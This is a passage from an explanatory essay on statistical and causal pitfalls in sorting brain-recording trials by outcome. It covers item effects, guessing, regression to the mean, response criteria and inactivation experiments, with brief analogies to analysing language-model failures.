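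The best combined models reached an AUC of 0.727. Three models did better than the item-response model at the conventional significance threshold, but none of the three improvements remained significant after correction for the many models tested. One of the three relied on a brain measure that had not predicted recall in the unadjusted analysis, which is another reason to suspect chance.

Including judgements of learning did raise the AUC, by 0.0116 on average, and the gain was consistent enough across people that chance is an unlikely explanation. So some information about a person's later memory, beyond what the pair itself predicts, was available soon after study. But the gain is small, and the best brain models may have come close to it. Halpern and colleagues claim only that the gain was reliable enough to detect, not that the judgements reflect a stronger cause of memory than the scanner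 signals do.

### Why the scans might have added nothing

Halpern and colleagues consider several explanations for their result. One is that there was little left to predict. People who concentrate throughout will rarely miss an easy pair through inattention, and three days of other experiences will cause some forgetting that could not be predicted from a scan. But the judgements of learning show that some of the variation in memory was predictable. Another possible explanation is that fMRI is too noisy. The sample was two to three times the usual size, and they calculate that they had more statistical power than most earlier studies, although 45 pairs gives few outcomes per person.

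People's brains might also differ too much for a model fitted to one group to work on someone else. The relevant activity may be in slightly different places, or people may learn in different ways. For example, activity in a region that processes speech sounds might predict memory only in people who learn words by sounding them out. On the point about location, Halpern and colleagues reply that their unadjusted models did work on new people. This only partly answers the objection, because item effects are similar in everyone almost by definition, so a model could pick them up across people and still miss state effects that vary between people.

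The experiment's most important limitation may be its repetition. Someone whose attention lapsed when a pair first appeared had four more chances to learn it. Repetition averages out momentary states but not the differences between pairs, so it makes a state effect harder to find. The judgement task also showed people each pair again, though the researchers think this mattered little over a three-day delay.

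Any adjustment of this kind can also hide a real cause. Suppose that concrete words are memorable because they bring an image to mind, and that the brain activity behind the image creates the lasting memory. If "pencil" produces the same amount of this activity in everyone, b_w will absorb its effect and measuring the activity won't improve the prediction. The method can detect such a cause only if the activity varies between people who see the same word. A state effect is therefore better evidence of a cause than an unadjusted difference, but finding no state effect doesn't show that the activity is irrelevant.

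### Memorable images

Deng and Federmeier asked a similar question about EEG. They showed 24 people 375 photographs that already had memorability scores from other viewers, and tested recognition two days later. Participants recognised 55% of the photographs and wrongly claimed to recognise 22% of new ones. An increase of 0.1 in a photograph's memorability score multiplied the odds of recognition by 1.4.

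The researchers focused on the N400, a negative voltage linked to meaning. It was smaller for photographs that people later recognised (−5.9 microvolts) than for those they forgot (−7.9). It was also smaller for the more memorable half of the photographs (−5.7) than for the other half (−7.9). These could easily be the same effect, since participants recognised 66% of the more memorable photographs and 44% of the less memorable ones.

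In a statistical model that included both factors, memorability remained a strong predictor. Each increase of 0.1 in the memorability score was associated with a change of 0.48 microvolts. The coefficient for recognition was close to zero and not significant. A later positive voltage, between 500 and 800 milliseconds, showed the same pattern. Deng and Federmeier conclude that activity linked to later memory may largely reflect properties of the items.

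The coefficient for recognition makes the state effect look smaller than it probably was. The model allowed the effect of recognition to vary with memorability, so the coefficient describes an image with a memorability of zero, and no photograph in the experiment scored below 0.2. For a photograph of average memorability, 0.71, the published coefficients imply a gap of about 0.8 microvolts between recognised and forgotten images, compared with 2.0 in the simple averages. (This assumes that the model coded forgotten images as 1, which fits the direction of the averages.) Deng and Federmeier also found that adding recognition to a model that already contained memorability significantly improved its fit for both the N400 and the later voltage.

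The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because a memorability score is an average over many viewers, while recognition is a single yes-or-no answer that is sometimes a lucky guess. When a precise measure and a noisy one are correlated, a regression tends to attribute more of their shared effect to the precise one.

### Evidence for a state effect

Much larger samples show more clearly that part of the subsequent memory effect remains after controlling for memorability. For *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance* (2023), Geissmann, Coynel and colleagues scanned 1,498 adults as they looked at 72 pictures, then asked them without warning to describe as many as they could. People recalled about 31 on average. The table gives the subsequent memory effect at example points in five regions on the left side of the brain, before and after controlling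 for memorability. The t-value is the average difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 4.8 were significant after correction for testing the whole brain.

| Region | t-value before | t-value after |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | 32.3 | 11.8 |
| Upper lateral occipital cortex | 28.7 | 11.5 |
| Lower lateral occipital cortex | 14.0 | 6.7 |
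| Intracalcarine cortex | 28.9 | 6.5 |

All five effects shrank but remained significant. The decrease was greatest in the intracalcarine cortex, an early stage of visual processing, where one would expect activity to depend heavily on the picture. The effect in the hippocampus fell to about two thirds of its original value. In parts of the fusiform gyrus, an effect appeared only after the adjustment, so item effects can hide a state effect as well as create the appearance of one.

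Cha's (2019) dissertation, *Isolating Item and Subject Contributions to the Subsequent Memory Effect*, gives more support to the traditional interpretation. All participants saw the same items, so Cha could estimate how much each item contributed to people's ratings of how strongly they recognised it. After Cha removed these contributions, the remaining variation in the ratings still correlated with activity in most of the original brain areas, and the effect became more robust. Cha concludes that subsequent memory effects mainly reflect processes unique to each person.

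A process unique to one person isn't necessarily a passing state, though. A falconer will probably remember "hawk" on a good day or a bad one. Adjusting for how memorable "hawk" is on average doesn't remove this personal advantage, so it can look like a state effect in an analysis of single items.

Analysing whole lists is one way round this problem. Before Falkenburg and colleagues, other researchers had analysed data from 97 people in the same project. They trained a classifier on each person's EEG to predict which words that person would recall. The average correlation between predicted and actual recall was 0.16, which fell to 0.12 after they adjusted for the word's memorability, its serial position, the list and the session. Serial position explained most of the decrease. They then averaged the EEG over all 24 words in a list and used it to predict what proportion of the list the person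 would recall. Every list has the same 24 positions, and differences between individual words largely average out. The correlation was 0.26 before adjustment and 0.22 after.

As a check, the researchers built artificial lists by mixing words from different lists in the same session, while keeping the proportion of recalled words in each list the same. If the EEG differed between recalled and forgotten words only because of the words themselves, averages over the artificial lists should have predicted recall about as well as averages over the real ones. But the correlation for the artificial lists was never above 0.03. Words studied within about a minute of each other evidently share something that affects both the EEG and recall, and a participant's interest in particular words can't explain it.

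Recordings from inside the brain fit this account. A 2023 analysis of epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes compared a classifier trained to predict recall of single words with one trained to predict recall of whole lists. They performed about equally well, and in both cases better recall went with less low-frequency and more high-frequency activity. The list classifier's output also tracked when individual words appeared and when recall occurred, although its training included no information about this timing. High-frequency activity in the hippocampus was more closely related to recall of single words, while in the prefrontal cortex it was more closely related to performance on the list. The overall similarity suggests that a shared internal process helps people learn both single words and whole lists.

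In the largest analysis of this kind, *Accounting for experimental factors diminishes neural measures of subsequent memory*, DeHaan, Halpern and Kahana (2026) attribute most of the subsequent memory effect to features of the stimuli. They used recordings from 375 patients who studied and recalled lists of words. After they accounted for each word's identity and position, brain activity still predicted recall, but it explained only an additional 3.9% of the variance. In an earlier study of 140 patients, *Predicting Effects of Brain Stimulation from Observational Data*, DeHaan and Halpern (2024) found that adding brain activity gave better predictions than the task alone, and that adjusting for the task changed which activity seemed relevant.

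### How these results fit together

The researchers disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. A state effect can exist without making up most of the unadjusted difference, and its share of that difference depends on the measure. In the EEG analysis of 97 people, adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.16 to 0.12, leaving three quarters of it. The proportion of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 2.6% to 1.4%, leaving a little over half. DeHaan and colleagues emphasise item effects, yet their 3.9% is larger than the 1.4% found by researchers who emphasised states. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, partly because electrodes inside the brain pick up a cleaner signal.

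Sample size helps to explain why Halpern and colleagues found no reliable state effect when others did. For an effect of a given size, the t-value grows with the square root of the number of participants. Dividing the adjusted hippocampal t-value of 11.4 from Geissmann and colleagues by √1,498 gives a standardised effect of 0.29. In a study of 57 people, the same effect would produce a t-value of about 0.29 × √57 = 2.2, which is just above the threshold for a single test and would usually fall below it after correction for multiple tests. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different tasks and analyses, but it shows how a small study could miss an effect that is clear in a much larger one.

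How much of the subsequent memory effect comes from the item also depends on the materials, so no single percentage can describe it. Halpern and colleagues chose word pairs to span a range of difficulty, and the photographs used by Deng and Federmeier had memorability scores from 0.2 to 1.0. When items differ this much, they will account for a large part of any difference between remembered and forgotten trials. The brain's state can account for more of that difference when the items are similar, common words. Halpern and colleagues recommend that future studies of state effects use items of similar memorability, show each one only once and collect more trials per person.

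## What other errors come from sorting trials by their outcome?

Even if an experimenter follows this advice, so that the remembered and forgotten words are equally memorable, the comparison can mislead. Some words may be in the wrong group, and the difference between the groups may reflect something other than how well the brain processed the words.

### Lucky guesses

Some of the words counted as remembered were actually forgotten and guessed correctly. If they produced the same brain activity as the other forgotten words, including them makes the measured difference between the groups smaller.

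Suppose a participant studies 100 words and truly remembers 50. The remembered words produce 5 microvolts and the forgotten ones 3, a true difference of 2. At the test, the participant recognises all 50 remembered words and correctly guesses "old" for 10 (20%) of the forgotten ones. The group labelled "remembered" then averages (50 × 5 + 10 × 3)/60 = 4.67 microvolts, and the measured difference falls to 1.67.

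The same guess rate does more damage when true memory is rare. If the participant truly remembers only 10 words and guesses "old" for 20% of the other 90, then 18 of the 28 "remembered" words are lucky guesses, and the difference falls to 0.71. In general:

measured difference = true difference × (a − b)

Here a is the proportion of the "remembered" group that the person truly remembers, and b is the same proportion for the "forgotten" group. In both examples b is zero.

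On a test with two options, guessing succeeds half the time. *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading* uses the standard correction, which doubles the percentage correct and subtracts 100. A score of 60% then implies that the reader remembered only 20% of the words, so two thirds of the correct answers are guesses. The formula corrects the overall score but doesn't show which correct answers were guesses, so it doesn't help with sorting the trials.

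The usual remedy for lucky guesses is to ask people how sure they are, as Wagner and colleagues did. *The increase in medial prefrontal glutamate/glutamine concentration during memory encoding* reports an experiment on names and faces in which participants chose the right name with high confidence on 36% of trials and with low confidence on 27%. The low-confidence answers were no better than chance, so the researchers grouped them with the errors. *When Memory and Metamemory Align* describes a test with a "complete guess" option, which lets researchers recode lucky guesses as failures.

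Another remedy is a test that people can rarely pass by luck. In *Hippocampal patterns and associative memory*, participants saw one item of a pair and tried to recall its partner. They recalled about 22% of the partners and gave a wrong one only about 1% of the time, so few of the correct answers could have been guesses. Other labels in the experiment were more likely to group different kinds of memory together. When participants recognised an item but couldn't recall its partner, they might have remembered some other detail or merely found the item familiar.

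### Selecting trials on a noisy measure

Wrong labels shrink a difference between two groups, but they can create an effect when a researcher analyses one group alone. Such one-group analyses are common in research on unconscious perception. In a typical experiment, researchers show a picture too briefly to see clearly and measure whether it speeds up the response to whatever comes next, an effect called priming. People do see the picture on some trials, so researchers often discard those trials and treat any priming on the rest as unconscious.

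Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, argues that selecting trials by reported awareness can by itself produce apparent unconscious priming. Suppose a person sees the picture on 100 trials, with 100 milliseconds of priming, and doesn't see it on another 100, with no priming. If the person's reports are wrong 20% of the time, the trials reported as unseen will include 80 unseen trials and 20 seen ones. They will show 20 milliseconds of priming on average, although no unconscious priming occurred.

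The same problem arises when researchers select people by their scores on an awareness test. Part of an extreme score is usually luck, so people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when tested again, an effect called regression to the mean. Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, illustrate it with 50 simulated people who take a test on which guessing gives 50%. Their true scores average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20. Eighteen people score below 50%, but fourteen of them have true scores above 50%.

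The size of the error depends on the test's reliability r, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people:

true mean of the selected group = M − r(M − m)

M is everyone's mean score and m is the selected group's mean score. In the simulation, r is 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2. If the selected group scores 35% on average, its true mean is 60 − 0.2 × 25 = 55%, which is above chance.

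Shanks checked this prediction with data from forty people who had searched for a letter among distractors and become faster on layouts that recurred. In a later test they indicated which quarter of the screen the missing letter belonged in, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Fourteen people scored at or below 25% in the first half of the test. They had been 116 milliseconds faster on the recurring layouts, apparently without knowing anything about them. But in the second half of the test, nine of the fourteen did better and two did worse, and the group's average rose by 8 percentage points.

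Much of the later debate concerns a 2012 study that reported unconscious arithmetic. One of its experiments excluded 25 of 42 participants for being aware of the sums. Shanks simulated the experiment with a model in which a single variable drives both awareness and priming, so priming without awareness is impossible. The simulated "unaware" group still showed 10.9 milliseconds of priming, compared with 15.2 in the original experiment.

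Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, replied that Shanks had overestimated the problem, arguing in part that their own awareness tests were reliable. Rothkirch and colleagues agree that regression hardly matters when a test is reliable enough, but they found that many awareness tests have reliabilities below 0.5. They also point out that the priming measured in the selected group is accurate, but the people in the group are more aware than their scores suggest.

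Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, accept Shanks's criticism but note that low reliability is hard to interpret. If nobody can see the pictures, there are no true differences between people to measure, so even a good test will have a reliability near zero. Their own remedy is to estimate, by resampling, how much priming misclassified people could produce, and then check whether the observed effect is larger. Two of the five significant effects they re-examined passed this check.

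*Predictions from masked motion with and without obstacles* offers another defence, that misclassification matters only if partial awareness can itself produce the effect. That is correct, but the dispute is often about whether partial awareness can do so.

The simplest safeguard is to select with one measurement and estimate with another. Shanks suggests using the odd trials of a single test for one and the even trials for the other. The same precaution applies to prompts. If a researcher picks out the few prompts on which Model A failed in a single run and reruns them, they will fail about 5% of the time, because they were never more likely to fail than the other prompts.

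### Willingness to say yes

Some people report a faint touch at the slightest hint of one, and others wait until they are sure. Signal detection theory separates this willingness to respond from the ability to tell a touch from no touch. It sorts trials into four kinds:

| | Person reports a touch | Person reports no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | hit | miss |
| No touch | false alarm | correct rejection |

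As *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* explains, the theory assumes that every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies at random. A touch raises the evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. The person reports a touch whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in standard deviations:

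d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose d′ is 1. With the criterion halfway between the two averages, the person reports 69% of touches and has false alarms on 31% of trials without a touch. If the person moves the criterion up by half a standard deviation, hits fall to 50% and false alarms to 16%. The person now misses more touches but is no worse at telling touch from no touch.

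Such a change can produce a difference in brain activity between hits and misses. Suppose the person uses the lower criterion for 100 touches and the higher one for another 100, and that a brain rhythm has a strength of 8 during the first 100 and 10 during the second. The rhythm's average strength is then (69 × 8 + 50 × 10)/119 = 8.84 for hits and (31 × 8 + 50 × 10)/81 = 9.23 for misses. An experimenter might conclude that the rhythm interferes with perception, although the person's sensitivity was the same throughout.

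Something similar seems to happen with the alpha rhythm. *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials* reports that people detected fewer touches when alpha activity over sensory and motor areas had been strong just before the stimulus. Their criterion was higher when alpha was stronger, and their sensitivity tended to be lower, but not significantly. They were also worse at locating the touch. A change in criterion doesn't easily explain that, so alpha may affect sensitivity too.

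The best check is to include trials without a stimulus. In *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity*, people were more likely to report a touch when alpha was weaker, and this relationship did not detectably depend on whether a touch had occurred, which suggests that alpha was related to their criterion for reporting one. *Distinct alpha networks modulate different aspects of perceptual decision-making* also links stronger alpha in a sensorimotor network to more cautious decisions, although the result was only just significant.

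A newer objection to selecting "unseen" trials also involves the criterion. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) recommends, with the support of most of its 32 authors, that researchers measure awareness on every trial. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues, 2026) replies that selecting the trials with the lowest visibility ratings does not isolate poor perception. In one of its experiments, people identified a shape correctly on 59.0% of the trials they gave the lowest rating and on 68.8% of all trials. Schmidt and colleagues consider the lower figure misleading because, even when people can distinguish two shapes well, random variation will leave some trials with evidence that favours neither.

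Their argument relies on a model in which every trial in a condition has the same sensitivity. If attention varies from trial to trial, low ratings will partly select trials with worse processing. An accuracy of 59% is above chance either way, so these trials are poor evidence for unconscious perception.

Subsequent memory experiments are partly protected from this problem because they record brain activity during study, and people apply their criterion later, at the test. Comparisons of a language model's responses usually lack that protection. A model may refuse a request because it detected a danger, or only because it was more likely to refuse any request. Harmless requests can help separate the two explanations, as trials without a touch do in touch-detection experiments.

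### Before, during and after

To study consciousness, researchers often compare trials where people see a faint stimulus with trials where they miss it. Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, argue that such comparisons mix the process behind the experience with its prerequisites and consequences.

Suppose a person sees an image on 50 of 100 trials. Attention was high on 40 of the seen trials and 20 of the unseen ones. The brain process that constitutes seeing and the storage of a memory of the image both occurred on all 50 seen trials and on none of the others. Sorting the trials by whether the person saw the image gives a difference of 40 percentage points for attention and 100 for each of the other two. All three differences are real, but we can't tell from them which process constitutes seeing.

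Prerequisites include random changes in how excitable neurons are. In one study that Aru and colleagues describe, a magnetic pulse to the brain was 15% more likely to make people see a flash of light at one phase of the alpha rhythm than at the opposite phase. This alpha activity came before the pulse, so it couldn't have been the experience of the flash.

Their example of a consequence is the activity of neurons in the medial temporal lobe that fire when a person reports recognising a picture and otherwise stay silent. This firing separates the two kinds of trial almost perfectly. Yet damage to this part of the brain impairs memory and leaves moment-to-moment perception intact. Even an AUC close to 1 can therefore come from something that happens after the process of interest.

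People also tend to perform better on trials when they see the stimulus, so seen and unseen trials differ in performance as well as awareness. Aru and colleagues cite an experiment by Lau and Passingham that compared conditions with equal performance but different reported awareness. Only the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex still differed between the conditions, whereas earlier studies had found differences across a wide network of frontal and parietal areas.

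Aru and colleagues doubt that any single experiment can separate all three. Timing can rule out some explanations, as it did for the magnetic pulse. Researchers can also remove a suspected consequence and see which activity remains. For example, activity that appears only when people have to report what they see is probably part of reporting. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* aims to separate reporting from perceiving.

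Timing also matters for the car-wash question. Once one response contains "walk" and another contains "drive", the model's activations will differ because the text differs. Comparing activations from before the recommendation avoids this, but the answer may already have been determined by then, and the model's reasoning may already be leading towards it.

### When failures are few

If a model fails on 5 of 100 trials, a researcher has to compare 5 trials with 95. The difference between the two averages is less precise than it would be with equal groups, though still unbiased. For measurements with a standard deviation of 1, its standard error is √(1/5 + 1/95) = 0.46, compared with 0.20 for two groups of 50. In simulations of brain rhythms, *How to Evaluate Phase Differences between Trial Groups in Ongoing Electrophysiological Signals* found that most measures had less than an 80% chance of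 detecting a real difference even when one outcome was only twice as common as the other.

Some statistics are also biased, because random variation can only push them upwards from zero. A common example is inter-trial phase coherence, which measures whether a rhythm is at the same point in its cycle on every trial:

ITC = |(1/N) Σ_k exp(iφ_k)|

Here φ_k is the phase on trial k. The formula treats each phase as an arrow of length 1, averages the N arrows and takes the length of the result. Identical phases give 1, as does any single trial. Random phases cancel more fully as N grows, and their typical value is about 1/√N, or 0.45 for 5 trials and 0.10 for 95. The failures would therefore appear far more synchronised than the successes even if neither group had any synchrony.

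To correct for this, researchers draw a random subsample of the larger group that matches the size of the smaller one, calculate the statistic, and average the results over many draws. *Saccade-related neural communication in the human medial temporal lobe* describes doing this 500 times to compare 253 trials with human faces and 480 with other stimuli. Subsampling makes the bias equal in the two groups, so it no longer creates a difference between them, though the bias itself remains. Some effects persist when the two conditions have equal numbers of trials, including the main effect in *Assessing the utility of frequency tagging for tracking memory-based reactivation*.

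For phase, another option is pairwise phase consistency, which compares the trials two at a time and does not have this bias. *Effect of amplitude correlations on coherence in the local field potential* reports that this measure fell to about zero where the phases seemed to be random, while ordinary phase coherence stayed above zero.

A similar bias affects the distance between a language model's average activations on failures and on successes. Suppose each trial gives 4,000 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1 and unaffected by the outcome. The expected distance is still about √(4,000 × (1/5 + 1/95)) = 29 for groups of 5 and 95 trials, compared with 13 for two groups of 50. The distance is a single number computed from both groups, so making them the same size wouldn't bring it to zero. A researcher can shuffle the outcome labels many times, keeping the group sizes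 the same, and check whether the real distance is larger than the shuffled ones.

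## Have experiments on the brain shown that such differences cause the outcome?

Even when researchers avoid all these errors, sorting trials shows only that some brain activity is correlated with an outcome. The activity might produce the outcome, follow from it or share a cause with it. Experiments on vision and memory have tried to tell these possibilities apart. The vision experiments have the advantage of removing item effects altogether, because a monkey can watch the same faint stimulus many times and give different answers.

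### Choice probability

In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) trained four monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. On each trial, the monkey kept its eyes on a central point while the dots appeared for two seconds, some moving together in one direction and the rest jumping about at random. The monkey then looked at one of two targets to indicate one of two opposite directions, and received a drop of water or juice if it was correct. When few or none of the dots moved together, the monkey's answers to the same stimulus varied.

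The researchers recorded from neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. Each neuron fires most for motion in one direction, its preferred direction, and the researchers made that direction one of the two possible answers. They then sorted the trials with a given stimulus by the monkey's answer and compared how many spikes, or electrical pulses, the neuron produced in each group.

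Suppose a neuron produces these counts on nine trials with the same stimulus:

| Monkey's answer | Spikes on each trial | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred direction | 24, 20, 17, 15, 12 | 17.6 |
| Opposite direction | 22, 18, 16, 10 | 16.5 |

Pairing each trial in the first row with each trial in the second gives 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. The count of 24 is higher than all four counts in the second row, 20 is higher than three of them, 17 is higher than two, and 15 and 12 are each higher than one. The preferred-direction trial therefore has more spikes in 11 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.55. Researchers call this AUC the neuron's choice probability.

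The invented counts match the averages in the experiment. Across 299 neurons, the mean choice probability was about 0.55, and the neurons fired about 7% more when the monkey chose their preferred direction. Individually, only about a quarter of the neurons had a choice probability significantly different from 0.5, but most of those were above it.

The dots' exact positions were usually random, so some trials contained slightly more motion in the preferred direction than others, which could have produced a small item effect. To check, the researchers showed some stimuli with exactly the same dots every time. In 24 neurons tested both ways, the choice probabilities did not differ significantly, so the neurons' firing and the monkeys' answers still varied together when the stimulus was identical.

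Britten and colleagues took this as evidence that signals from MT feed into the decision, and they cited three other findings. The relationship disappeared when they moved the dots to a part of the screen that the neuron did not respond to. In two of the four monkeys, the neurons that were best at detecting weak motion also tended to predict the answer best. The difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the neurons' response and then stayed constant. The researchers argued that a signal sent back from the decision would have grown gradually as the monkey made up its mind.

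### Predicting a choice without causing it

Neighbouring neurons share some of their random variation. A neuron that contributes nothing to a decision can therefore predict it, because its firing rises and falls with that of neurons that do contribute. If a neuron's firing has a small correlation ρ with the evidence that determines the choice, and both follow normal curves, then:

choice probability ≈ 0.5 + 0.45ρ

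Suppose the evidence for a decision is the average firing of 10,000 neurons. If their noise is independent, each neuron's correlation with the average is 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and its choice probability is 0.505, which would be very hard to detect. Now suppose the noise in every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.01. Averaging cancels most of the independent noise but not the shared part, so each neuron's correlation with the average rises to about 0.10 and its choice probability to 0.545. But a neuron outside the 10,000 that shares the same noise also has a correlation of about 0.10 with the average and a choice probability of 0.545, even though the decision would be the same without it.

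The decision can also influence the neuron. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron’s causal effect*, tested for this feedback in V2, an early visual area. Two monkeys judged whether a pattern of dots looked near or far while its depth changed at random 96 times a second. The researchers compared the average depth at each moment before "near" answers with the average before "far" answers to measure how much each moment influenced the choice.

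Depth early in the two-second stimulus influenced the choice much more than depth near the end. If the neurons predicted choices only because their noise fed into the decision, their choice probabilities should have declined over the trial too. Instead, the average choice probability levelled off after about half a second and stayed level.

The effect of rewards was also hard to reconcile with a purely causal explanation. Choice probabilities were lower when a large reward was available. On a purely causal explanation they should have been higher, because the monkeys made better use of the stimulus on those trials, so neurons that carried information about it should have predicted their answers better. Nienborg and Cumming suggest that a monkey starts a trial with an expectation, such as "near", which both biases its answer and strengthens the responses of neurons that prefer near stimuli.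 When the monkey relies more on the stimulus, the expectation affects its answer less. In line with this, a neuron's response was about 16% stronger on average when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred depth. The change multiplied the response to the stimulus instead of adding a constant amount, much as attention does.

Britten's team and Nienborg and Cumming drew different conclusions from similar time courses. Britten's team expected a direct influence on the decision to be steady because they assumed that the monkeys gave roughly equal weight to the whole stimulus. Nienborg and Cumming measured the weighting in their own monkeys and found it was uneven. The answer may also differ between brain areas. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports an early, steady choice signal in V2 of one monkey, and a signal in the neighbouring area V1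 whose timing suggests feedback.

Nienborg and Cumming conclude that feedback explains at least part of choice probability. They acknowledge that a complicated enough pattern of shared noise might also account for their results. A later review by Macke and Nienborg, *Choice signals in sensory cortex*, adds other possibilities, including an unobserved input that affects both the neuron and the choice, and effects left over from the previous trial. Repeating a stimulus removes differences between items but does not rule out any of these explanations.

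### Switching the neurons off

A more direct test is to stop the neurons from firing and see whether decisions change, much as one might ablate part of a language model. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, did this in two monkeys that judged the direction of motion. They compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which is involved in choosing where to look. During such decisions, LIP neurons' firing rates gradually rise or fall, and they change faster when the motion is stronger. Many researchers had therefore thought that these neurons add up the evidence, or at least reflect the running total.

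The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that firing had stopped. They measured sensitivity by how steeply the monkey's answers changed as the motion became stronger.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the drug | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT activity did, but the monkeys could apparently do the task without LIP. Silencing it did not significantly shift their answers towards either target. Silencing MT impaired performance. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the dots to a part of the screen that the silenced MT neurons did not cover, so the drug had not simply made the animals drowsy or careless.

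The LIP injections did affect behaviour in a different task. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the injection about 9 percentage points less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. A failed injection therefore can't explain why motion judgements were unaffected. Katz and colleagues conclude that the choice signals in LIP may come from feedback or extensive training, and that the decision does not depend on them.

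In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) found a similar mismatch in mice trained to compare the contrast of images and report their decision by turning a wheel. Activity related to the movement appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex, but silencing biased the mice's choices only when applied to visual areas or one frontal area.

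### What a missing effect can mean

A null result from switching off a brain area is hard to interpret, because the rest of the brain may compensate. To look for such compensation, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, 2022) silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked performance from the first trials onwards. Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

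In the first hundred trials after the first injection, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. Across sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were initially right about 60% of the time when the correct target was on that side, and 80 to 100% of the time when it was on the other. In most sessions, the bias faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by the five hundredth, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also weakened from one session to the next.

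An average over a whole session could miss much of an effect like this. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and between sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough working neurons nearby to compensate almost immediately. They also point out that the earlier experiment used conspicuous moving elements, which a monkey might judge without adding up evidence over time. But Katz and colleagues also found no disruption with the moving dots used in older studies.

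The experiments agree better on sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues found a clear bias in all their monkeys but no consistent loss of sensitivity. This may mean that LIP affects which target a monkey favours, while other areas judge the motion. But the researchers silenced LIP on only one side of the brain, and the other side also carries evidence for both answers, so silencing one side might produce mainly a bias even if LIP does help to judge the motion. LIP probably plays some part in these decisions, though a much smaller one than its choice probability of 0.70 would suggest if it measured influence.

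Jeurissen and colleagues note that silencing one brain area can disrupt others that depend on it, so a change in behaviour doesn't always show that the silenced neurons are normally responsible for that behaviour.

### Sorting trials while the neurons are silent

Experimenters can also combine the two methods by measuring choice probability before and after switching the neurons off. If an area's neurons can't fire, they can't send signals to the rest of the brain, so any choice signal that remains there must come from a source other than the silenced area.

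Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, did this in MT and in V4, a visual area involved in recognising shapes. They recorded local field potentials, which are electrical signals from groups of neurons. These signals partly reflect the input an area receives, so they continue when its own neurons stop firing. They measured how well the strength of different rhythms in these signals, shortly after the stimulus appeared, predicted the monkeys' choices.

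Before the injections, rhythms of 70 to 150 cycles per second had a choice probability of 0.521, which fell to 0.501 when the neurons were silent. For rhythms of 30 to 70 cycles per second, it was 0.526 before and 0.521 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slower rhythms were partly related to the outcome of the previous trial.

Hou and colleagues interpret the faster signal as causal and the 30-to-70-cycle signal as non-causal. Their evidence is stronger for the second conclusion, because a signal that survives when an area has no output can't be influencing the choice through that area. But the faster rhythms closely follow the firing of local neurons, so silencing those neurons would remove a choice signal from these rhythms whether the signal had helped produce the decision or had arrived as feedback. The study does show that a single area can carry both kinds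 of signal at once, and in such an area the question of whether "the" choice signal is causal has no single answer.

### Stimulating the brain when memory is likely to fail

Memory researchers have tried to intervene by using the subsequent memory effect to trigger brain stimulation. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018), Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues tested 25 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. The patients studied lists of twelve words, did arithmetic and then recalled as many words as they could.

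The researchers recorded each patient's brain activity for at least three sessions without stimulation, then trained a classifier on it to predict which words that patient would recall. In a later session, a computer applied the classifier to each word as the patient studied it. If the predicted chance of recall was below 50%, the computer stimulated the brain for half a second. This is called closed-loop stimulation because brain activity controls when the current is switched on. On a random half of the test lists, the computer still made predictions but did not stimulate.

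The classifiers predicted recall on the unstimulated lists with an average AUC of 0.61. The researchers compared stimulated words with words on those lists that the classifiers had also predicted would be forgotten. Stimulating the left lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, multiplied the odds of recall by 1.18. The researchers also estimated a 15% relative increase in the chance of recall, which would raise a 25% chance to about 29%. The evidence for this effect was modest (p = 0.04), but the result was also significantly better than in patients stimulated elsewhere, whose recall fell slightly but not significantly.

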